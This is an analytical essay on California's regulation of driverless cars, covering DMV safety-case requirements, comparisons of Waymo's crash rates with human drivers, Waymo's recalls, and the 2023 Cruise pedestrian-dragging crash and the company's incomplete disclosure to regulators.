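The evidence a company needs depends on the argument it makes. At 65 miles per hour, a car that brakes firmly, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 140 metres to stop, plus the distance it travels while identifying what is ahead. If it recognises closures at 200 metres, there is some margin. A reviewer would ask whether the measurements included rain, darkness and cones that another car had knocked over. Even if all the tests had gone well, the reviewer would also question the argument itself, because a car that stops in a live freeway lane avoids the roadworks but creates a new hazard.

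The DMV wants the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid", and a company's description of its safety case must cover five areas. Functional safety deals with faults, such as a failed sensor. Safety of the intended function deals with harm that occurs when nothing has broken, for example when low sun blinds a camera that is working properly. The other three areas are cybersecurity, safety in day-to-day operations and "artificial intelligence safety".

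The California DMV says this last term addresses "risks unique to machine learning". It removed the term's capital letters from the draft because the term does not refer to any particular standard, and the rules do not define it. A driving system learns much of its behaviour from examples, so engineers cannot check it line by line as they might ordinary software, and it may fail in scenes unlike those it learned from. A safety case would need to explain how the company chose its training data and how it looks for such failures. Many AI researchers use the term more broadly, to include the risk that systems pursue goals their makers did not intend.

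Within these areas, the company must address fourteen topics, including maintenance, crash response and misuse by passengers, or explain why one does not apply. The California DMV requires the description of remote operations to state the average and longest communication delays between the car and the people assisting it, and how the company tested that the system can cope with them. The description may also state the expected fleet size, which gives the DMV a chance to ask about problems that a few test cars would not reveal. The fourteen topics come from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group that carmakers and SAE set up in 2019, so the industry largely wrote the outline that its own companies now follow.

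Of the published standards that companies can use for guidance, UL 4600 is the closest to the DMV's approach. The standards body Underwriters Laboratories first issued it in 2020, and Koopman was its principal author. It lists hazards and questions that a safety case for an automated vehicle should address, but does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a design. It also calls for an assessor independent of the people who built the case. Under the standard, companies should also track safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show in service that a claim was wrong. In the roadworks example, one indicator might be how often a car recognises a closure from less than 140 metres away.

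California does not require UL 4600 or any other single standard. The DMV reasons that no standard covers the whole subject, so a company should say which ones it used and how. This flexibility suits a young technology, but it makes two companies' safety cases hard to compare. The DMV's first draft included safety performance indicators in its definition of a safety case, but the adopted definition leaves them out.

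### Who checks the evidence

The California DMV assesses applications for driverless cars by reviewing what the company submits. The application rules do not include a drive with a DMV examiner, which a teenager must take to get a driving licence. The DMV said in 2025 that its approach "preserves the self-certification model". Its staff have ten business days to tell the company whether the application is complete. They then examine the data and the safety case and discuss them with the company, with no deadline for a decision.

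The DMV does not automatically receive the evidence behind a company's safety case. Its 2025 proposal called for a completed safety case with supporting evidence. After companies objected, the agency settled for descriptions of both, saying the full material "may be highly technical and voluminous". A reviewer might therefore read that a company tested its cars on several hundred layouts of roadworks without seeing the results. The DMV can request more material and bring in outside experts, who must sign confidentiality agreements, but it does not have to do either. State law protects trade secrets in the applications, so independent researchers may never see the parts they most want to examine.

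A company's authorised representative must sign, under penalty of perjury, the documents that identify the test vehicles, and the DMV may suspend or revoke a deployment permit if the company submitted incorrect or misleading information. These penalties deter lying, which matters given what regulators later said about Cruise, but they do less to prevent sincere overconfidence. Engineers who have spent years on a system may overlook the same hazard in the safety case that they overlooked in the design, and sign it in good faith.

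Koopman has for years urged regulators to make developers follow the industry's own safety standards and to have compliance checked independently. In filings to the CPUC in 2023, San Francisco's Municipal Transportation Agency and County Transportation Authority argued that the state was deciding on expansion without systematic information about driverless cars that stopped in traffic or got in the way of buses and fire crews. They wanted companies to report such events and to expand in steps tied to their performance. The 2026 rules require reports of immobilised vehicles and continue the reporting after deployment, but they do not make expansion depend on reaching any particular level of performance.

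According to the California DMV's summary of their replies, companies objected mostly on grounds of burden and relevance. They said that explaining the cause of every hard stop would take a lot of manual work, and that counting harmless manoeuvres would mislead the public. They also objected to a proposed requirement to send the DMV a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change, because the DMV had not specified which changes were material. The agency gave way on all of these points. It also dropped fixed deadlines for answering its requests for information, and now expects a good-faith response within a reasonable time.

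Some of these concessions matter little. A DMV analyst could not usefully read an explanation of every hard stop by a fleet that drives millions of miles. Losing the updates to the safety case matters more, because a company can install new driving software without applying again. It has to send the DMV a new description only when it next applies for something that requires one, or when the agency asks. Until then, the cars on the road may differ from the ones the DMV reviewed.

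## What the safety record shows after the drivers were removed

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, more than 5,000 times the minimum the DMV requires for an application. That is enough to compare their crash rate with human drivers' for most kinds of crash, though not yet for fatal ones. Waymo's rate is much lower in those comparisons. Over the same years, the company recalled its fleet several times for faults that barely affect a crash rate.

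### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's own researchers have done much of this work. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo's crashes were taken from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The human benchmark came from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven, limited to the same places and the same types of vehicle and road. Waymo had significantly fewer crashes that caused any injury, caused a serious injury or set off an airbag. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's crash rate was not significantly higher than the human benchmark for any of the eleven crash types.

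Waymo updates these comparisons on its website. Its latest figures show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The second figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers.

Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared third-party liability claims against Waymo with those against private cars in the same zip codes. People make these claims when they hold the other vehicle responsible for damage or injury. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had no injury claims and three property-damage claims, or 0.78 per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers. Three claims is a small sample, but even the top of the 95% interval, about 2.3 per million miles, is below the human rate. *Credibility-Weighted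 Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a larger study, which covered 25.3 million miles in four cities. That study also compared Waymo with people driving recent models, to check whether newer cars explained the advantage, and the gap hardly changed.

This method also has a weakness, because Swiss Re had to estimate how far its insured drivers travelled each year, as *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) points out. If that estimate was too low, the calculated human claim rate was too high.

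*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the main independent study and comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. It compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, counting only crashes serious enough to report to the police. The study is a preprint and relies on Waymo for the mileage.

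| Study | Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo's reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% | 87–99% |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Airbag crashes between vehicles at intersections | 91% | 76–98% |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | 88% | Statistically significant |
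| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Injury claims | 92% | Statistically significant |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Police-reportable crashes | 68% | 60–75% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Injury crashes | 81% | 68–89% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271 million | Injury crashes | 82% | About 79–85% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271 million | Serious injury or death | 95% | About 85–99% |

The intervals in the last two rows are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes and assume the human benchmark is exact. Like the other intervals, they allow for chance but not for a badly chosen benchmark.

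### Disputes over the human benchmark

Driverless car companies report far more of their crashes than human drivers do. Until June 2025, NHTSA required the companies to report any physical contact, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. For human drivers, NHTSA estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police.

The choice of which incidents count as crashes can reverse the comparison with human drivers. The IIHS sample contains 372 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars. If all of them counted, Waymo's crash rate would be 7.4 per million miles, over 80% higher than the human rate. Teoh and colleagues read the company's account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They kept 64, including the doubtful cases. For Waymo's rate to equal the human one, they would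 have had to wrongly exclude 139 crashes, nearly half of the 308 incidents they left out.

Errors on that scale seem unlikely, but the accounts are not neutral. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify crash reports from every company and found that the written accounts often omitted important facts. The model classified 18% of the crashes that set off an airbag as too minor to report because the accounts never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided that mistake by taking airbag data from a separate field in the reports.

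Waymo instead multiplies the human injury-crash rate by about 1.47 to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this adjustment, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag crashes, where the reduction is also 82%, so its advantage does not depend on the correction.

Location makes a bigger difference, especially in San Francisco. Waymo uses a human benchmark there of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS use 1.27. Waymo's benchmark covers the counties where it operates, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and includes unreported crashes. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than either benchmark, 90% fewer by the company's figures and about 76% fewer by the institute's. But for all police-reportable crashes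 in San Francisco, the institute found a reduction of only 35%.

Neither benchmark adjusts for time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, but researchers cannot correct for this because the human mileage data are annual totals. If robotaxis do a larger share of their driving late at night than people do, the comparison is unfair to Waymo. Differences in speed may favour Waymo, since nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also noted that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

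These crash-rate comparisons all exclude freeways. Waymo's driverless cars did not drive on freeways during the IIHS study, and the company says it still has too few freeway miles to publish a comparison. The 82% reduction is therefore not evidence for or against California's decision to bar those cars from freeways in November 2026.

The injury figures partly measure how many people were aboard. About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS crash sample were empty, while a human-driven car always has at least one person who can be hurt. Jang estimated that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash causes an injury. The benefit can still be real, since an empty car on its way to its next passenger puts fewer people at risk. Waymo's airbag figures are a useful check because its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

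### Deaths and other companies

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports on these cars from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers in the same areas would have about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and does not publish a separate comparison for deaths. It says its fleet has not driven far enough for a statistically reliable result.

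Waymo's record is also weak evidence of how safe its competitors are. IIHS noted in its statement on the study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), that other companies do not volunteer their driverless mileage, so it is impossible to know how often their cars crash. Crash rates do seem to differ between companies. Chen and Shladover found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's, although both companies had passed through the same state permit system.

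Even for Waymo, results from one city may not hold in the next. In the IIHS study, its crash rate in Austin was slightly above the human rate, but that was based on only two crashes in about half a million miles. After 21 million miles there, the company reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The early figure was too uncertain to justify either alarm or confidence, but regulators have to decide on an expansion with about that much data.

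### Failures that a crash rate misses

When a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, other drivers must stop too. Waymo's cars drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. In December 2025 the company issued a recall, a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). Waymo said it had finished fixing them remotely with new software on 17 November, before the recall.

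The fix does not seem to have been enough. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the incidents reported to the agency happened after the software update. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so these violations did not add to its crash rate.

The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the behaviour was harmless. Drivers must stop because a child might step out from behind the bus, though usually none does. By the rule of three, 30 violations without a collision would rule out only a risk above one in ten per violation. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, so the incidents do not show that Waymo's cars are worse than people at obeying this law. That comparison would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met, which can't be worked out from a mileage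 total.

Waymo's cars had a different fault on flooded roads. On 4 April 2026 someone had to pull an empty Waymo from high water in San Antonio. On 20 April another drove onto a flooded road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour, and Salado Creek carried it away. Crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reported that the software had recognised the hazard and slowed the car but had not stopped it.

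Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day, then recalled 3,791 vehicles. It still had no full remedy in mid-May, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Waymo's published crash comparison does not include San Antonio, so the incident there would not have affected those figures even if someone had been hurt.

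The June 2026 recall concerned road closures. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past signs marking a ramp as closed. Five months later, Waymo recalled its fleet again because cars had entered closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company issued another recall that day because its cars did not stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand.

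| Recall | Vehicles | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passed stopped school buses |
| April 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for standing water, then drove into it |
| June 2026 | Thousands | Passed ramp-closure signs and entered freeway construction zones |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals |

The power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused trouble mainly because so many cars stopped at once. Human drivers make mistakes too, but driverless cars in a fleet run the same software, so one event can stop them all. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stalling on any given day, the city has an average of one stalled car a day. If the stalls are independent, the chance of ten or more on the same day is less than one in a million. If the cars instead all stall together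 on one day in every thousand, the average is the same, but about once every three years the city has 1,000 blocked lanes.

Stalled cars can do harm without a collision. Waymo's figures include crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo, but not the minutes a fire engine spends stuck behind one. A delayed ambulance could lead to a death that would not appear in any of the crash studies.

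### Average safety, rare hazards and obedience

An overall crash rate is an average of the rates in different situations, weighted by the share of miles driven in each, so failures in rare situations barely affect it. If a car met a flooded road once in every 100 million miles and always drove in, those errors would add only 0.01 crashes per million miles to Waymo's current rate of 0.67, even if each one caused an injury. A fleet driving 100 million miles a year would still put a car into floodwater about once a year.

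A low crash rate also does not show that a car will obey public instructions. People use stop arms, closure signs and hand signals to direct drivers, often because of a danger the drivers cannot see. A car that ignores an officer may get through safely many times, but the officer still needs to be able to rely on it stopping, for example before sending firefighters across the road. A car could also obey every officer and still be poor at avoiding collisions.

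Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, a group of state safety officials, welcomed the IIHS findings in GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026). Smart Cities Dive quotes him as saying that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". He is right about average safety, since one car in a creek does not cancel a 68% reduction in crashes. But when a fleet shares its software, a single incident can also reveal how every car would behave in the same situation. NHTSA's documents on the flooding recall include an estimate that all 3,791 vehicles had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

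### Judging the original permits

Waymo's safety record gives considerable support to the decision to let it carry passengers without drivers on city streets. By the company's figures, its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If people would otherwise have driven those miles, waiting for more certainty would have meant hundreds more injury crashes, though only some of them in California.

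But the regulators did not have this evidence when they decided. In 2021 and 2022, the last two full years before the CPUC approved paid driverless rides, Waymo drove about 850,000 driverless miles, only 70,000 of them in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found no police-reportable injury crashes in those miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about one such crash over that distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none roughly a third of the time. The regulators had to rely on Waymo's engineering, its testing with safety drivers and their trust in the company. Waymo's later success cannot show how well the regulators, who had also approved Cruise, assessed any of these.

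The large studies also omit the comparison most relevant to the permit decision, between driverless cars and the same cars with safety drivers, which were the alternative at the time. They use ordinary motorists as the baseline instead. A trained safety driver might have stopped a Waymo at the school bus or the edge of the water. Waymo's published mileage covers only driving without a human at the wheel, so the crash figures cannot show how much safety, if any, was lost when the company removed its safety drivers.

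## The suspension of Cruise in 2023

General Motors (GM) owned about 79% of Cruise, which had used the same permits as Waymo and reached paid driverless service first. In August 2023 the CPUC voted to let Cruise expand in San Francisco. Less than two months later, one of its driverless cars ran over a woman and dragged her along the street. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after that, because of how the car had behaved and what the company had failed to tell the agency.

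### The crash and the pullover

The fullest technical account comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. Cruise filed a redacted version with the CPUC in January 2024, together with an inquiry by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into the company's dealings with regulators (Cruise, 2024).

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing the road at Fifth and Market Streets against the signal. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 miles per hour without braking, carried her on its hood and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her into the next lane. The driver fled. The Cruise car was driving in that lane at about 18 miles per hour, and she landed in front of it 0.78 seconds before it reached her. That was the last moment when braking could have prevented the collision. The car started to brake half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

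Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. After the impact, the car stopped within two seconds, paused for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove forward with her underneath. It went about 20 feet and reached 7.7 miles per hour by Exponent's measurement, or 7 by the DMV's. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

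The car moved because its software misjudged where it had been hit. After a collision, the software estimated how serious the impact was, based partly on where the car was hit, and chose a response. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but the software treated a side collision as less severe and had the car pull over to the outermost lane, which gets a car out of traffic after a minor knock.

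The software located the impact using the tracked positions of nearby objects just before contact. It had tracked the woman accurately until the Nissan hit her, but only intermittently afterwards. In the last moments before contact, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the adjacent lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and began to pull the car over.

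Even then, the car should not have needed to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop.

The car stopped because one rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction requiring an immediate halt. It never recognised that someone was underneath. Quinn Emanuel reported that Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, told colleagues it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, because its programming allowed it to travel up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to pull over.

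Exponent found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. In the terms of a safety case, this was a failure of the intended function, meaning that the parts worked but the design was wrong for the situation. The pullover was supposed to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, but in this case it increased the danger.

A safety driver would probably have reduced the harm. Exponent estimates that people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and the car began its second movement 1.8 seconds after the impact. A driver who reacted only to the impact might have been slightly too late to prevent that movement, but could have cut short most of the seven seconds before the car came to rest. A driver who had seen the Nissan hit the woman would have had almost three more seconds to react. Cruise's remote assistants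 were no replacement for a safety driver. The company later told the DMV that the assistants were connected to the car at the time, but that it moved on its own and they gave it instructions only after its final stop.

### What Cruise knew the next morning

Within minutes, Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but not the robotaxi dragging her. News reports were blaming the robotaxi for the whole accident, so executives concentrated on correcting them. Soon after midnight, staff drafted a statement for reporters saying that the robotaxi had stopped immediately after the impact, which they did not yet know was false.

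At 3:45 a.m. Cruise's director of systems integrity, Matt Wood, posted in an internal channel with 77 members that the car had moved again after the collision. When asked whether the woman had been under the car, he said he believed so. At 6:28 a.m. staff received a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the car dragging her. Managers discussed the matter in meetings at 6:00 and 6:45, and by then more than a hundred employees had been told.

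Cruise decided not to correct the public statement. Well into the afternoon, its communications team kept telling reporters that the car had stopped at once and showing them a video that ended at the impact. The first public report of the dragging seems to have been a *Forbes* article on 6 October, based on what a San Francisco politician had said.

Early that afternoon, Cruise's engineers also asked whether to ground the fleet until they could fix the software. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the evidence did not justify it, given the cars' overall safety record. Cruise said this was its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles, which was some evidence that such crashes were rare but did not show that another car would behave differently in the same situation.

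### The meetings of 3 October

Cruise spoke to five sets of officials that day. Its approach was to play the 45-second video and wait for questions. Quinn Emanuel reconstructed the meetings from internal messages, notes and interviews with 88 employees and contractors.

| Officials | What they saw | Discussion of the dragging | When they received the full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Full video, with connection problems | None | Not requested |
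| NHTSA | A video that froze, and that Cruise once paused at the impact without resuming | None | That afternoon |
| DMV and California Highway Patrol | Disputed | None | 13 October |
| CPUC, by telephone | Nothing; whether Cruise offered a video is disputed | None | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire departments | Full video, several times | Officials noticed the movement and Cruise confirmed it | Viewed in the meeting |

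As the last row shows, the dragging was obvious to anyone who could see the video properly. Two of the Cruise employees in that meeting had never watched it before, and one described the car's second movement as a "jolt of lightning".

The California DMV and Cruise give different accounts of their meeting. The DMV said in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) that the footage ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not disclose any later movement. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video.

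Much of the evidence suggests that Cruise played the full video. Most of its employees who attended remembered the full video, and Wood's media player listed no other file. During a later meeting, one employee messaged another that they had shown the DMV everything but that officials "did not notice". But the agenda for the meeting linked to a 12-second clip, one Cruise employee agreed with the DMV's account, and a forensic examination of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to, and that a poor internet connection had probably kept the officials from seeing the end. If so, both sides may have described the meeting honestly.

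Neither account includes anyone from Cruise telling the DMV that the car had dragged a woman. Some employees recalled Wood mentioning that the car had gone to a "minimal risk condition", but nobody could have learned from that phrase that a person was trapped under the car. Steve Gordon, the DMV's director, was at Cruise's offices that morning for a meeting, arranged before the crash, about expanding the company's San Francisco fleet. Three hours earlier, a senior vice president had emailed him a summary of the accident that left out the dragging.

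Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead. It blamed poor leadership, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA within hours and showed it to three city departments, which it would have been unlikely to do if it wanted to hide the contents from the DMV.

This argument explains Cruise's plans before the meetings better than its silence afterwards. Notes from a preparatory session for NHTSA suggest that Cruise's deputy general counsel considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". She attended both the NHTSA and DMV meetings, where nobody raised it. After the first meeting, a colleague wrote that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. Interviewees gave second-hand accounts of an employee saying after the DMV meeting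 that "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel accepted that two senior employees may have felt relieved, but did not think this proved an initial intention to deceive. Even without that intention, employees could have chosen later not to correct a regulator's mistake.

Cruise and GM hired the investigators, who did not interview any regulators. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a legal scholar, observed that the report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but included nothing about GM's. Even so, the report contains a great deal that embarrassed the company that paid for it, which makes its factual account more believable than its judgement about intent.

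### The suspension orders

On 10 October the DMV wrote to Cruise and asked for the complete video. Cruise waited three days and then presented a different video, made with footage from six cameras, which lacked the angles that showed the impact and the pullover most clearly. DMV officials said this was not the video they had seen before and insisted on the original, which Cruise uploaded that day. At another meeting on 16 October, officials accused Cruise of misleading them. A Highway Patrol official said the company had an "affirmative duty" to tell them such things whether or not they asked.

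The DMV issued two orders on 24 October, one for each driverless permit. It gave two grounds for each.

| Permit | Ground concerning the cars | Ground concerning the company |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The vehicles were not safe for public operation | Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology |
| Driverless testing | Public safety required an immediate suspension | Cruise's omission made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public |

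The crash had involved a car operating under the deployment permit. The California DMV (2023) extended the suspension to driverless testing because it suspected that the test cars would respond to a pedestrian the same way. Cruise could request a hearing, but a request would not delay either order.

The DMV treated Cruise's omission as a misrepresentation, though it did not accuse the company of making a false statement in the meeting. It reasoned that the omission had hindered its ability to judge the cars' safety promptly. This ground made the suspension harder to lift. Cruise corrected the software with an update in a November recall covering 950 driving systems, but the DMV also wanted the company to explain why it had not shared complete data at the start and to show that its procedures had changed.

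The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for the suspension and allowed Cruise to keep testing with safety drivers. The agency thus moved the company back to the first stage of the permit system instead of banning it from the road. It did not gain the explicit power to restrict a permit instead of suspending it until 2026.

The CPUC suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers the same day, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. Within three days, Cruise also stopped its driverless service in other states, where California's orders did not apply. It later paused testing with safety drivers as well.

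### Penalties and closure

The suspensions were the most serious action that any regulator took against Cruise. The fines that followed were small.

| Authority | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC | $112,500 | Allegations that Cruise had covered up the incident |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Two crash reports that omitted the dragging |
| US Justice Department | $500,000 | A false record in a federal investigation |

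The CPUC had accused Cruise of withholding information for 15 days and then publicly claiming to have shared it proactively. Cruise offered $75,000 in January 2024 and eventually agreed to pay the larger sum reported in Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

NHTSA penalized Cruise over its written crash reports. Companies must describe what happened before, during and after a crash within a day, and again on the tenth day. Cruise left the drafting to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging when he wrote the first report. He asked two of the company's lawyers and a communications director to approve it, and none of them added the dragging. In the second report, Cruise said there were no updates. It first mentioned the dragging in a report on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

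Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, Cruise also had to report regularly on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations for at least two years. A review of its earlier filings had found four more crash reports that lacked necessary details. Those crashes were at low speed and caused no severe injuries, but the reports suggest that Cruise's incomplete reporting began before the October crash.

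In November 2024 Cruise settled a criminal charge over the same reporting. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes an agreement under which prosecutors would hold off prosecuting for three years while Cruise co-operated and improved its compliance. Cruise accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. This is in tension with Quinn Emanuel's finding ten months earlier that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead, but the two do not strictly contradict each other, since the charge concerned a written report and the law firm had looked mainly at the briefings. No court ruled on intent, because the agreement avoided a trial.

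By then Vogt had left, and Cruise had dismissed or parted with most of the executives involved and cut its workforce by 24%. On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work. It cited growing competition and the time and resources needed to expand the business, and said it would concentrate on driver assistance for private cars. Cruise's driverless permits in California were still suspended. GM did not name the crash as the reason, but more than a year without a driverless service in its home city had left Cruise well behind Waymo.

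### Whether the permit system worked

There is a good case that the permit system worked. The DMV stopped Cruise's fleet 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it received the full video. It did not need to go to court or prove that the cars were worse than human drivers on average, and Cruise could not have kept the cars on the road by requesting a hearing. The order applied only to Cruise, so Waymo's service continued, and the public kept whatever safety benefit it offered. No other pedestrian is known to have been harmed by the fault before Cruise fixed it, and Cruise never carried another passenger in California without a driver.

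The suspension also had effects that a fine could not. The three financial penalties came to about $2.1 million, a minor expense for a company backed by a carmaker, but losing permission to operate stopped the business. Other permit holders could see that a regulator would treat a failure to disclose as a reason to take their cars off the road.

The opposite argument begins with those 22 days. Cruise's engineers had asked on the first afternoon whether to ground the fleet. The DMV could not consider the question because it did not know what they knew, and the cars kept driving with the same fault. The agency says it learned of the second movement from "another government agency", which it did not name. By the time it wrote to Cruise on 10 October, the dragging had been in the news for four days. The DMV was not supervising Cruise closely if it had to learn from others what the company had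 discussed in a meeting of a hundred people.

Peter Finn of the Teamsters, a union that represents drivers, called the suspension "too little too late" in a statement reported by KQED. He thought regulators should make sure that the cars were safe before the public shared the road with them. More test miles would probably not have met his demand, since the crash required a very unusual sequence of events, but a closer look at the design might have. Even before the crash, a reviewer could have asked how the car detected where it had been hit, how often it got this wrong, and whether it should ever drive away after hitting something that might be a person. But the rules at the time did not require a safety case, and the DMV had relied largely on the company's certifications.

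San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, said the suspension vindicated concerns the city had been raising for months. His office had already asked the CPUC to reconsider its August decision. His remark is consistent with both readings of the suspension, which can be seen as a success or a failure of oversight because the DMV acted on the danger, but only after someone was hurt.

The two readings concern different parts of the system. The DMV's power to stop the cars worked well once the agency had the facts, but its means of getting the facts did not. That weakness limits the power to stop cars, because a regulator that depends on a company for information can act no sooner than the company tells it the truth.

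### Relying on the permit holder for evidence

The company that operates a driverless car has nearly all the evidence about what the car did, because it owns the cameras, the sensor records and the software needed to read them. It also has the most to lose if the evidence is unfavorable. Cruise briefed the DMV on its worst accident on the same day it hoped to discuss a larger fleet.

Removing the safety driver increases this dependence. A safety driver works for the company but is also a witness who can talk to the police at the scene. After the October crash, the people who knew most about the car's movements were engineers reading data files and remote assistants in Arizona. Cruise does not seem to have interviewed the assistants until more than a week later. According to the interviewer's notes, one of them had been able to see and hear the bumps.

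Even outsiders who study the case have to use the company's material. Koopman (2024) took most of the references in his analysis of the crash from the two reports that Cruise commissioned. Exponent also relied on data from Cruise and said it could not guarantee that the data were complete.

Penalties for concealment can help, but they have to be large if discovery is unlikely. Suppose that disclosing a damaging fact would cost a company an amount *D*, and that if it hides the fact, there is a probability *q* that the regulator finds out anyway. It then bears the original cost plus a penalty *F*. Hiding the fact costs *q*(*D* + *F*) on average, so a company that cared only about money would disclose it only if

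*F* > *D*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

If the chance of discovery is one in two, the penalty has to exceed the cost of disclosure. If it is one in ten, the penalty has to exceed nine times that cost. At those odds, fines of $2.1 million would only deter a company from hiding facts that would cost it less than about $235,000 to disclose. Disclosing a fault that might ground a fleet would cost far more. The threat of losing a permit is a much stronger deterrent, if the company believes the regulator will learn enough to carry it out.

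This calculation covers only deliberate concealment. If Quinn Emanuel is right, much of what went wrong at Cruise was confusion: a paralegal who had not heard the news, executives who missed the briefings, and an engineer with a bad internet connection. A penalty cannot make people report what they don't know, but it may persuade a company to spend more on getting its reports right, which NHTSA and the Justice Department both required Cruise to do.

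Cruise may not have been worse than its peers. Dan Luu, who wrote a summary of the Quinn Emanuel report, thinks the behaviour it condemned is normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies would have been. He attributes the clash with regulators to a difference in culture between technology firms and industries used to safety regulation. His comparison is based on impression rather than measurement. If the comparison is correct, replacing one company's managers does not solve the problem, and regulators should expect the same behaviour from other permit holders.

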